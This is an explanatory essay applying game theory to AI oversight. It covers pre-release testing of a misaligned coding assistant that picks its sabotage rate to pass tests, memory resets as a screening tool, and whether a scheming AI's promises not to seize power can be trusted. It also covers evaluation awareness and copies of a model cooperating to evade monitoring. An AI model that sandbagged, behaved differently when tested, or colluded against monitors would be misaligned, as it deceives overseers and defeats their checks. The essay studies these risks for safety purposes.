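The maker now has a reason to keep the AI's honesty from falling below 88.2%, because Alice would switch to partial trust and the maker would earn less. At that level of honesty, Alice makes about $5,900 on average, which more than covers the cost of a run. In equilibrium, the maker usually supplies this AI but 8% of the time supplies one that always steals. Alice sometimes runs the AI first and sometimes trusts it partly without checking. On average, she gains about $3,400 and the maker gains about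 $17,200.

This works only if the AI can't tell partial trust from full trust. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the AI always sees the other player's choice before acting, learning its probabilities never leads to an equilibrium that is better for both sides. The company with the customer-service agent has this problem, because the agent knows what access it has before it does anything.

But randomness can help when privacy is the problem. If Alice's partner in the startup draws the password at random from a private source, running a copy reveals only that every password is equally likely. The startup can go ahead, and Alice can still use the copy to check how likely her partner is to cheat in other ways. Kovařík and colleagues show that in some games, this weaker kind of simulation makes both players better off while exact simulation doesn't.

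### Agents that watch simulations of themselves

In the games so far, only one side could look ahead. Kovarik and colleagues consider two AI agents that both watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. The agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

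Showing the agents one simulation doesn't get them to cooperate. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so agents that have watched one know they are real. Their choices can't influence anyone who acts later, so they defect whatever they saw.

The solution is to let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, whose agents watch another, and so on. To stop this going on forever, the device has a 1% chance of failing to start each new simulation. The agents at the deepest level then act without having seen a simulation. The agents one level up watch them and then act, and this continues until the real agents have seen the whole sequence.

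An agent that has watched, say, 40 simulations doesn't know how many levels are above it. The chance that it is real is only 1%. Suppose both agents follow the rule of cooperating unless any simulation they have watched included a defection. If a real agent defects, it gains 2 (5 instead of 3). If a simulated agent defects, everyone above it sees this and defects, so its real counterpart loses 2 (1 instead of 3). An agent that cares only about the real payoff therefore compares

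- gain from defecting: 0.01 × 2 = 0.02
- loss from defecting: 0.99 × 2 = 1.98

The agent cooperates because it might be the simulation, as in the argument for one-boxing. But here it doesn't have to settle any dispute about decision theory, because the other agent directly watches what it does.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly with a 99% chance of another round each time, where the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Repeated games allow a huge range of outcomes, so this arrangement does too, including bad ones. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is a form of extortion in which one agent has to let the other exploit it whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. As in repeated games, agents also won't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if both know a fixed limit on the levels of simulation,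 because they would defect at the last level, then at the one before it, and so on.

The method could work today for very simple agents. Suppose two donors will each give generously to a charity only if the other does. Each could write a program that reads a list of earlier results and outputs an amount, and a trusted third party could run both programs through the nested simulations. The programs receive only numbers, so they can't detect which level they are on. If the agents made the donations from real bank accounts, the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems. For anything as complicated as a customer-service agent, other ways of building trust will probably be easier.

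### Testing before release as a game

A developer that tests an AI before release also runs the other player first, but it sees only the AI's answers to a sample of inputs. The AI may also act strategically. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the release of a coding assistant. The company gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks, and users will give it 10,000 more if it is released. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write code with security holes once it is in use. An aligned assistant never writes such code. The company releases the assistant only if it finds no security holes in the code from the tests.

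The simplest analysis assumes that a misaligned assistant writes a hole in a fixed 1% of tasks. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. If the assistant passes, the odds that it is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000, which seems like a strong reason to release it.

Now suppose that a misaligned assistant chooses its own error rate, p. It can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tasks, so it has to use the same rate for both. It values each hole in real use at 1 and gets nothing from writing secure code or from staying unreleased. On average, it can expect

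(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is the number of holes it writes if the company releases it. Raising p increases the second but reduces the first. The product is largest when 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)^1,000, or about 37%. After it passes, the probability that it is misaligned is

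(0.5 × 0.37) ÷ (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 27%

The perfect test record that seemed to rule out misalignment now leaves more than a one in four chance of it. Running more tests hardly helps, because with N tests the assistant's best rate is 1/(N + 1), and its chance of passing them all stays close to 37% however large N is.

But the tests greatly reduce the damage. After release, the assistant writes about 10 holes in 10,000 tasks. Including the cases where the company catches it, a misaligned assistant causes an average of 3.7 holes, compared with 10,000 if the company hadn't tested it. Ten times as many tests would cut both the 10 and the 3.7 by a factor of about ten. Because this assistant picks the rate that produces the most holes on average, no assistant with a constant error rate would do more harm, whatever its motive.

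The results are even better if the assistant gets some value from compliant use. Let v be the value it puts on completing a real task securely, when sabotaging one is worth 1. Suppose it considers raising its error rate from zero to a tiny number ε. For each real task, it gains about ε(1 − v) from extra sabotage. But its chance of release falls by about 1,000ε, which costs it 1,000εv per task. Sabotage doesn't pay if

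1,000v ≥ 1 − v, which means v ≥ 1/1,001

The full solution confirms this. The best rate is

p = 1 − 1,000/(1,001(1 − v))

as long as this is positive, and zero otherwise. It reaches zero exactly at v = 1/1,001. So even an assistant that valued sabotaging a task 1,000 times as much as doing it properly would never sabotage one, because it would have too much to lose by failing a test.

Relying on that result in practice would be a mistake, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating conclusions about the model as conclusions about reality. In the model, the company notices every loophole. A real assistant might find subtler ways to pursue its aims that no test would catch, and it would have no reason to give those up. The model also assumes that the assistant can't distinguish tests from use. If it can, it may behave well in tests and differently afterwards, so the tests are a poor guide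 to what it will do, and running more of the same kind doesn't help. OpenAI's measurements of evaluation awareness suggest that an assistant's ability to tell the difference depends heavily on how realistic the tests are.

An AI does not need to reason about tests to behave differently in them. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to breed digital organisms that replicated slowly, by checking their replication rates in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else. Training could select for similar behaviour in an AI that has no concept of a test.

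### Making the AI unable to remember

The coding assistant can't adjust its behaviour partly because it doesn't know whether it has faced the same choice before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition "absentmindedness". It is a form of imperfect recall, the game-theory term for an agent forgetting something it once knew.

One of their examples shows how absentmindedness changes the best choice. A player can meet the same decision three times and choose each time to continue or exit. Exiting at the third decision pays 10, continuing through all three pays 1, and exiting earlier pays nothing. Someone with a memory would continue twice, exit and collect 10. An absentminded player who always makes the same choice gets at most 1. If the player continues with probability x each time, the average payoff is

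10x²(1 − x) + x³

This is largest at x = 20/27, or about 74%, where it is about 1.83. The game has the same structure as the coding assistant's release, with two tests followed by one real task. Continuing corresponds to writing secure code, and exiting at the third decision corresponds to sabotage that gets past the tests.

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) treat memory loss, usually a defect, as something a developer can impose on an AI by copying it or resetting it after every test. The AI knows how the tests work but not whether its current task is one of them.

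According to Chen and colleagues, this has two effects. A misaligned AI sometimes misbehaves during a test because the task might be real, and the developer catches it (the *screening effect*). An AI that passes the tests still behaves well some of the time in real use, because the task might be a test (the *disciplining effect*). The coding assistant showed both effects. The company caught it 63% of the time, and when it wasn't caught, it sabotaged only one real task in about 1,000.

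Chen and colleagues mostly study a more hostile AI, which would rather stay unreleased than do a real task properly. Suppose a good act in real use is worth −1 to this AI and a bad one 9. It would accept behaving well up to 90% of the time, because at that rate its expected payoff from release is zero (0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 9 = 0). Suppose also that a good act is worth 1 to the developer and a bad one −1, and that the AI has a 50% chance of being aligned and always behaving well.

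If the developer demands a perfect record, the hostile AI behaves well slightly less than 90% of the time and is almost certain to fail at least one test in a long series. The developer then releases only aligned AIs and gains 0.5 on average.

A more lenient rule does better. The developer can run a great many tests and release any AI that behaves well in just under 90% of them. The hostile AI then behaves well just often enough to pass. After release, it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the developer, so the developer's average gain is close to

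0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

Under the strict rule, the developer loses the useful work that a hostile AI would do to get released. But the lenient rule makes sense only when a bad act doesn't harm the developer much more than a good act helps. If one leak did as much harm as 100 properly handled conversations did good, the developer would do better to screen out this AI.

The lenient rule works only if the AI believes that the developer will enforce it. If a misaligned AI is worth releasing anyway, the developer has no reason to reject one that falls below the pass mark, and an AI that foresees this has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that without a binding commitment, the developer can't do better than releasing only aligned AIs, which is worth 0.5 here. The strict rule needs no such commitment, at least when the developer would lose by releasing a misaligned AI.

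A developer could instead let the AI remember its tests but choose their number at random. For example, it could draw a number from 0 to 99, run that many tests, and make the next task real if the AI has behaved well throughout. The hostile AI's best plan is to misbehave in its first task, so the developer catches it unless the draw was 0. But if the draw is 0, the developer has to release an untested AI, and a developer that suspects the AI would rather run a test first. The scheme therefore requires the developer to commit to following the draw. Chen and colleagues prove that if the AI has a memory and the developer can't make this commitment, tests don't improve the developer's results against an AI this hostile. Imperfect recall is valuable mainly because it works without the commitment.

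Screening also works even if the AI notices some clues about whether a task is real, as long as there are enough tests and every clue it could see in real use sometimes appears in tests too. If even one clue appears only in real use, screening is no longer guaranteed to work.

The developer must also be able to imitate the task convincingly and recognise bad behaviour when it happens, and the AI must care only about what happens in real use. A customer's question about a bill meets these conditions better than a project that takes months and depends on many other people. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the developer must remove them before each test. Chen and colleagues add that if AI systems turn out to have welfare, running them repeatedly with altered memories may be unethical.

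Predicting what a strategic AI would do in a realistic version of these tests would be much harder than in the examples. Finding the best strategy under imperfect recall is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems, some of them about testing AI agents in simulation, and found that a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny ones. Faster methods found strategies that no small change would improve, but a completely different strategy might still be better. An evaluator who used these methods to find the worst an AI could do might therefore underestimate it.

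### Adding commitments and incentives

Alice's trust game shows how much a commitment can add. In the cooperative equilibrium, she gains $16,250. Suppose she could bind herself publicly to run Bobble's AI slightly more than five times out of six, perhaps by paying the programmer in advance and letting a public lottery decide when to skip the run. Stealing would then always be worse for Bobble than honesty, so the AI would never steal. Alice would gain

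25,000 − (5/6 × 7,000) ≈ $19,170

The promise has to be credible, because once Alice knows the AI is honest, she will want to skip the run and save $7,000. Bobble could solve the problem without any runs by binding itself not to steal, but then it would have to resist a temptation of $125,000 (the $150,000 it could steal minus the $25,000 it earns honestly). Running the AI still requires a commitment, but a much weaker one.

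Penalties also work better when Alice can commit to how often she runs the AI. Suppose a regulator fines Bobble $100,000 whenever a run reveals a dishonest AI. If Alice can't commit, Bobble still cheats 7% of the time, because that is the rate at which a run is worth $7,000 to her. The fine lets her run the AI less often, but her average gain stays at $16,250. If she can commit, running the AI slightly more than half the time is enough to keep Bobble honest, and she gains about $21,500.

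The regulator could also pay for the runs. If it gave Alice slightly more than $7,000 each time, she would always run the AI, and Bobble would always make it honest. But she might be tempted to hire a cheaper, less careful programmer and keep the difference, so the regulator would have to check the quality of the runs as well as whether they took place.

The company with the coding assistant faces a similar temptation to treat isolated security holes as honest mistakes, because it has spent heavily on development. An aligned assistant that makes an honest mistake in one task out of 1,000 would fail the company's tests 63% of the time, almost exactly as often as the misaligned one. If the company excused each hole with a probability of 50%, the misaligned assistant would risk only half as much by sabotaging a task. It would then refrain from sabotage only if it valued compliant use at least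 1/501 as much as sabotage, roughly double the earlier threshold of 1/1,001. If the company excused every hole, the assistant would have to value compliant use as much as sabotage.

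## Whether accurate prediction makes an AI's promises credible

A company can test an AI before release and withhold it if it misbehaves during testing. Some bargains offer no such protection, because one side has to hand over something valuable first and rely on the other's promise. The usual example in decision theory is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

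In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a man is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

Once the hitchhiker is in the city, he is like a Newcomb player who can already see the million in a transparent box. An agent that follows CDT or EDT would keep the $1,000 at that point. It can foresee this in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it there. An FDT agent would pay, so it can honestly promise to and survives.

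*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man stranded in a desert who promises to reward a driver later for rescuing him. The man can't lie convincingly and never does anything he expects to be worse for himself, so the driver doesn't believe him. Parfit argues that the man can't save himself by deciding to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do something they know they won't do. He would have been better off as a trustworthy person, someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for them.

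Parfit thinks that if people should always do what is best for themselves, a man can have good reason to make himself trustworthy and still act irrationally when he pays. He compares this to a father who faces an armed robber and rationally takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. What the father does under the drug's influence is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind yourself to pay, it is also rational to act as if you had.

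The driver needn't care who is right as long as the man pays, but the question matters more to people who rely on a very capable AI. An AI that agreed with Parfit would have a reason to get rid of its trustworthiness once it had what it wanted, unless it expected to need someone's trust again.

### How accurate the forecast has to be

An AI that its developer can still shut down is like the hitchhiker, and the developer is like the driver. The AI wants something from the developer, such as computing power, wider access or less supervision. In return, it promises to cooperate later, when the developer may no longer be able to make it do so.

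The two sides need very different accuracy. Let R be the probability that the driver's forecast is right, the same for men who would pay and men who wouldn't. If death counts as zero, their expected results are

- for a man who would pay: 999,000R
- for a man who wouldn't: 1,000,000(1 − R)

The hitchhiker does better as someone who pays when the driver's accuracy, R, is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. This is slightly lower than EDT's threshold of 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem, because the hitchhiker pays only if the driver rescues him, while a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 whether or not the predictor is right. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* argues, without the numbers, that even a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces gives the hitchhiker a strong reason to be someone who pays.

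The driver in the story doesn't need much accuracy either, because she risks so little. If the trip costs her $10, she breaks even when 1% of her passengers pay. People who give an AI more freedom could lose far more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a broken promise would cost them 99 times what a kept one would gain them. If p is their confidence that the AI will keep its promise, they should accept only when

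p > 99(1 − p), which means p > 0.99

If a predictor is right 99% of the time, an AI that it predicts will keep a promise isn't necessarily 99% likely to do so, because the likelihood also depends on how many AIs would keep such a promise. Suppose 10% would, and the predictor is right 95% of the time both about them and about the AIs that wouldn't. Out of 1,000 AIs, it would predict that 95 of the 100 keepers and 45 of the 900 others will keep the promise. Only 95 of those 140 predictions, or 68%, would be correct. If a broken promise loses about 99 times what a kept one gains, anyone who relied on these predictions would lose, on average, about 31 times the value of a kept promise for each promise they accepted.

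The table repeats this calculation for other shares of keepers. These figures are illustrative too, since nobody knows the real share.

| Share of candidates that would keep the promise | Confidence after a favourable forecast that is 95% accurate | Accuracy needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 99.99% |

A predictor can do better by being strict. When people reject an AI that would have kept its promise, they lose only what they would have gained by trusting it, so they can tolerate doing this often. If 10% of AIs would keep their promises and the test passes only half of those, people can still be 99% confident in an AI that passes, as long as the test passes no more than about 1 in 1,800 of the AIs that would break theirs.

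The hitchhiker's low threshold also depends on the driver acting on her forecast. Let a be the chance that people release an AI that would keep its promise, and b the chance that they release one that wouldn't. If release is worth V to the AI and keeping the promise costs it k, keeping it pays when

a(V − k) > bV, which means b/a < 1 − k/V

For the hitchhiker, k/V is 0.001, so a needs to be only slightly larger than b for keeping the promise to be worthwhile. An AI that had promised half of everything it gained would need a to be more than twice b, which requires a forecast that is right more than two-thirds of the time. If people release every AI or none, a equals b, and an AI never benefits from keeping its promise. In the example with 10% keepers, sensible people with a 95% accurate predictor would release none.

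### The case against trusting an AI's promise

In the most ambitious bargain, people would let an AI become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, in exchange for its promise to devote a large share of the universe's resources to a future that people would want. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose authors also devised FDT, argues that nobody should accept this offer.

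One reason to doubt a superintelligent AI's promises is that it probably wouldn't value keeping them for their own sake. People evolved a general distaste for cheating because that was easier to evolve than a precise sense of when cheating would benefit them. Training is unlikely to give an AI the same distaste, and even people often break promises to those who have lost the power to resist, as European colonists did with Native Americans. The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its promises later, because nobody could punish it.

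The AI might be able to bind itself to a promise, but people couldn't tell whether it had. In the supplement's analogy, they are like someone buying a used car for $8,000. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, the purchase makes sense only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. A clever salesman who notices that the buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one will offer a broken one. Similarly, an AI could keep its promises only to people who can check its reasoning.

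This is the case in which a equals b. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the AI would give them half of what it gains. They expect a quarter of its gains on average, which is better than anything they could hope for from a reckless competitor's AI, so they release the AI. But they would have released any AI that looked about the same to them. An AI that foresees this loses half its gains by keeping the promise and gets nothing in return, so the 50% estimate was far too high.

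The supplement accepts that promises can work between agents that understand each other well enough. The institute behind it analysed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their programmers used different languages. Two superintelligences might manage something similar, but people can't read an AI's reasoning this way.

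The claim about honour seems the weaker part of this argument. It rests on an analogy with evolution, which never aimed at honesty, whereas developers can train for honesty directly. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their deals, but predicts that the trait will fail in a superintelligence. The claim that people can't tell AIs that will keep their promises from those that are pretending is stronger, because even a small proportion of undetected pretenders is enough to ruin a bargain with such high stakes.

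### Whether a narrow forecast is enough

Noosphere89 (2022), replying to Nate Soares in *Logical Decision Theories*, suggests that people may be able to stop an AI from tricking them into a bad deal just by drawing out particular things it knows. Noosphere89 assumes that AI systems will improve slowly enough for people to keep up, and that containing one is easier than Soares thinks.

The driver needs to know only whether the hitchhiker will pay. A developer can also examine an AI far more closely than the driver can examine a stranger, by testing copies of it and reading its activations.

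However, these methods mostly show what the AI intends now. Even a perfect lie detector would establish only that the AI sincerely expects to keep its promise, and the AI could be mistaken. In the trust game between Alice and Bobble, a test run showed Alice the act she cared about, but a developer can't yet run the future AI that will have to keep the promise.

Pessimists add that bargaining would be pointless, because people who understood an AI well enough to verify that it would keep a complicated bargain could probably build one that helped them unconditionally. This argument is convincing for a promise about the far future, but much less so for a promise to report every security hole the AI has found, which people can partly check without understanding the AI's values.

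### Agents that would keep their word anyway

*Honorable AI* proposes finding an AI with roughly human abilities that keeps promises even to those who can't predict it. People would offer it half the universe in exchange for preventing anyone from building other advanced AI for 1,000 years. If it promised to do this, they would release it and let it make itself more capable.

The argument requires that the AI never lies and that it can turn itself into an agent that will do a given thing. When people ask whether it will carry out the deal, it can only answer with a truthful yes or no. If it prefers the deal to no deal, it commits itself and says yes. Parfit's man cannot commit himself this way, because he knows that he will never act against his own interests.

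People would still need a very accurate forecast, this time of the AI's character. Selection works only if the test passes far fewer pretenders than honourable AIs, a condition stated in the proposal. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is honourable enough and the test passes half of those. For people to be 99% confident that an AI that passes is honourable enough, the test could pass only about 1 in 2 million of the others. Testing more candidates until one passes doesn't help, because each attempt also gives a pretender a chance to pass.

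An AI that knows it is being tested for a trait has good reason to fake it. *Honorable AI* therefore suggests growing societies of AIs in simulations, where they don't know about the people outside, and reading what they write to each other about promises. It rejects the shortcut of training an AI to write good essays about Parfit's hitchhiker, because a language model that has read the debate could write one whether or not it intended to keep its promises.

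The proposal also relies on a comparison with people. Its author believes that some humans would keep such a promise to aliens, and that it would be feasible to pick one out, but suspects that most normally honourable people wouldn't. Nobody has faced this choice, so there is no record to check. The AI might also feel entitled to lie, since people would eventually pause its world if it refused.

### Whether the forecast lasts

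The man who makes the promise in the desert is the same man when he reaches the city, but the AI that has to keep a promise may be far more capable than the one that made it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests thinking of the two AIs as different people, and points out that few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. Even if the earlier AI were completely sincere and a forecast of its behaviour completely accurate, that would not establish what its successor will do.

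Running a copy to see how the later AI would act doesn't solve this, because the developer would have to make the copy as capable as the later AI, keep it contained and convince it that its power was real. The developer could rely on the AI's record instead, but a record is limited as a guide to how an agent will act in a situation unlike any it has met.

Even a small risk at each upgrade adds up. Suppose the developer is certain that the present version would keep its promise, but each upgrade has a 5% chance of removing that disposition. After ten upgrades, the chance that the disposition remains is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To keep that chance at 99%, the risk at each upgrade would have to be about 0.1%.

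*Honorable AI* is more optimistic because it considers careful self-improvement much easier than creating a trustworthy new mind from nothing. The AI also might not need to change much. A mind at the top of the human range that ran 100 times faster and could copy itself might already be able to do what people asked. The forecast would then have to account for less change in the AI, but the promise might have to last for the equivalent of a million years of the AI's experience.

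*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests either letting an AI think about its values until they settle and then making a deal, or making short deals and renewing them. Short deals look more practical because the developer can repeat its tests on each new version of the AI, but they stop working when the AI no longer needs a renewal.

### Deals that rely on payment and checking

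People can avoid much of the forecasting problem by paying only after the AI has done its part. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* applies this to AIs that secretly pursue their own aims but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI has poor alternatives to a deal, since it expects its developer to replace it with a more capable model that may have quite different aims.

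The developer would offer to donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the vulnerabilities it knows about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for examining the AI's records and could judge whether it had kept the deal. This would give the AI a stake in people remaining in control.

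How much forecasting remains depends on what people are buying. The *taxonomy of barriers* distinguishes three kinds of purchase:

| What people buy | When they can check it | Which copies have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the AI is misaligned | Mostly at once | One copy, once |
| Useful work, such as safety research | Some at once, some only years later | Often many copies over a long period |
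| A promise not to seize power | Probably only afterwards | Nearly all copies, wherever the stakes are high |

People hardly need to trust an AI that is selling them evidence. If it shows them how it hid a flaw in a safety test, they can look at the flaw. A promise not to seize power still raises the problem in Parfit's hitchhiker, because people have to rely on the promise before they can see whether the AI keeps it. Holding the AI's payment in escrow wouldn't protect them, since an AI that succeeded in seizing power wouldn't need the money. The proposal is therefore a good way to buy evidence but a weak way to buy a promise not to seize power.

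Checked deals have their own problems. A promise by one copy in one conversation may not affect what other copies do, so Redwood Research suggests training the AI on documents about the agreement. The period in which a deal is both useful and possible may also be short, because an AI could quickly go from being so weak that ordinary supervision is enough to being so powerful that no offer would satisfy it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that paying $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming could teach an AI to scheme and save the evidence to sell.

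### How an AI could predict people

In a deal with delayed payment, the AI has to trust people to pay. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount, has a 1% chance of seizing all of them, and is offered 5% of them for cooperating. Ignoring what it would lose if an attempt failed, it does better to cooperate if it thinks people are more than 20% likely to pay. If its chance of seizing everything were 50%, being 20% confident of payment wouldn't be enough even if people offered it everything. A larger offer can make up for some distrust, but Redwood Research notes that an implausibly large one may look like a trick.

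An AI can't run a copy of its developer, and the developer controls almost everything the AI sees and remembers. Developers also routinely invent situations to test how their models behave. An AI offered payment for confessing may reasonably suspect that the offer is another test, and that it will be retrained instead of paid.

An AI can't legally own property or enforce a contract, so people could take back money in an account they had opened for it. A foundation with independent trustees would reduce this risk, as would payments that people can't reverse, such as letting the AI use computing time immediately.

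There is very little evidence so far about how models respond to real offers. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks, in some cases with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money made no more difference than the chance to take an objection to Fish. The result suggests that a way to object can change a model's behaviour, but not that payment can.

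Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* makes three proposals for developers that want an AI to believe them:

- never deceive AIs in situations that resemble a genuine deal
- choose a special piece of text, and never lie to an AI when that text is present
- compensate AIs that harm their own interests by helping people, especially if someone deceived them

The second proposal works like a more accurate predictor. Suppose 1% of the offers an AI sees are genuine. If every genuine offer carries the special text and only 1 in 10,000 false ones does, 99% of the offers that carry it are genuine.

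Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for a company. The company would mark honest statements with a pair of tags, remove those tags from anything its customers type, log every use and publish a compliance report each quarter. It would also save the weights of deployed models so it could compensate them later. The AI would learn about the policy from its training data, which the company controls, so a dishonest company could fake the evidence. Forethought hopes that advanced models will be able to tell real discussions of the policy from invented ones.

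The *taxonomy of barriers* argues that an AI capable enough to be dangerous might be able to judge for itself whether an offer is genuine. If it does AI research for its developer, it needs accurate beliefs about how easily people can deceive an AI, and it can use them to estimate how hard an offer would be to fake. It can ignore the possibility that everything it knows is false, since it could do nothing useful in that case. But developers can already implant plausible false beliefs at moderate cost by training a model on invented documents. An AI that understood its developer's methods this well would probably also know which of its own work nobody can check.

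Being honest with AIs also makes it harder to predict them. Testing an AI in invented situations is one of the best ways to find out whether it would break a promise, but each invented offer gives it another reason to doubt real ones. Forethought would let companies keep using invented situations but forbid false offers of cooperation, except with models that must withstand every kind of deception. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a superintelligence would break its promises, but still argues that people should keep theirs. It objects to users who promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer and never meant to pay.

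## What language models and people do when told they are predicted

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) would keep its promise to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on how training affects models' views on decision theory, the leading models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. This is weak evidence that they would keep such a promise, because models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Most research so far has studied answers to hypothetical questions or games that models play for points.

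### What models answer when someone describes the boxes

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, reports that all nine models tested chose to take one box rather than two, although a Mistral model did so only when pressed. Their answer differs from the most common one among philosophers. In a 2020 survey, 39% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one, and among decision theorists the split was 73% to 20%. But in a 2013 survey of the online rationalist community, 63% favoured one box and 7% favoured both. That community has written a great deal about FDT, and models have probably trained on a lot of that writing.

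*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes a similar check in early 2026 on seven newer models, which all took one box too. Its author then asked whether they would change their answer if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. By the formula given earlier, evidential decision theory (EDT) now favours one box only if the predictor's accuracy, R, satisfies

R > 0.5 + 1,000/(2 × 1,001) ≈ 0.9995

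With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Qwen declined to answer, and the other four stayed with one box. Grok calculated roughly the same values as DeepSeek but still took one box. Neither EDT nor FDT supports taking one box here unless the predictor is almost perfect, so some models may have learned "one box" as the answer to a famous puzzle without applying a decision theory.

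These were a handful of conversations, and the wording may have influenced the answers. No model stood to win anything, and nobody had run a copy of one beforehand to decide what went into the boxes. The 2025 post gives another reason for caution, because an agent facing an unreliable predictor gains by saying it will take one box, whatever it plans to do.

### Separating skill from preference

A model might also choose one box because it misunderstands the theories. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that helps rule this out. Its capability questions, such as which act causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in a given case, have agreed answers. Its attitude questions ask what the agent should do when CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend different acts. A model could score perfectly on the capability questions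 while preferring either theory.

Models that were better at working out what each theory recommends also tended to prefer EDT's answers. Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the pattern again, and also reports that letting a model use more computation on its answers raised both its accuracy and its preference for EDT. Differences in training can't explain the effect of extra computation, because the weights stay the same when a model thinks for longer. The effect doesn't show that EDT is correct, since longer reasoning might also give a model more chance to recall what it has read in favour of one-boxing.

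Anthropic is interested in this because copies of a model that leans towards EDT might cooperate with each other without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. Leaning towards EDT might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with the model.

The trend may instead be towards FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

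In one of those 12 cases, a perfect predictor sends an agent a letter asking for $100 million. A scandal would cost the agent $150 million. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. EDT recommends paying, because an agent that has the letter and pays can be sure there is no scandal. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Mythos 5 refused, but it also recognised the puzzle, named the paper it came from and noted which answer is correct according to that paper. It may therefore have given the answer it thought the examiner wanted, and Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness could have played a part.

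The evidence for FDT is weaker for Opus 4.7. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, members of the team behind the question set reviewed the questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT and set aside 16 that also test something other than a preference between theories. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will teach an agent to behave as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time, which counts as siding with CDT, although someone who rejects CDT could easily give the same answer.

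That left 17 questions. On 13 of them, the team thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer, so a preference for FDT can't explain why Opus 4.7 departed from EDT. Only two were clear cases where FDT recommends something different from ordinary EDT. The team tentatively plans to add more questions of that kind, which would make it easier to tell what the models lean towards.

### How training can change a model's preference

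Kimi K2.6's views on decision theory were fairly easy to change. The experimenters trained it on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and graded each one by its average score against the other 15. The training then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose 8 of the 16 cooperate:

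- a cooperating answer meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 ≈ −0.07
- a defecting answer meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so it averages (8 × 2)/15 ≈ 1.07

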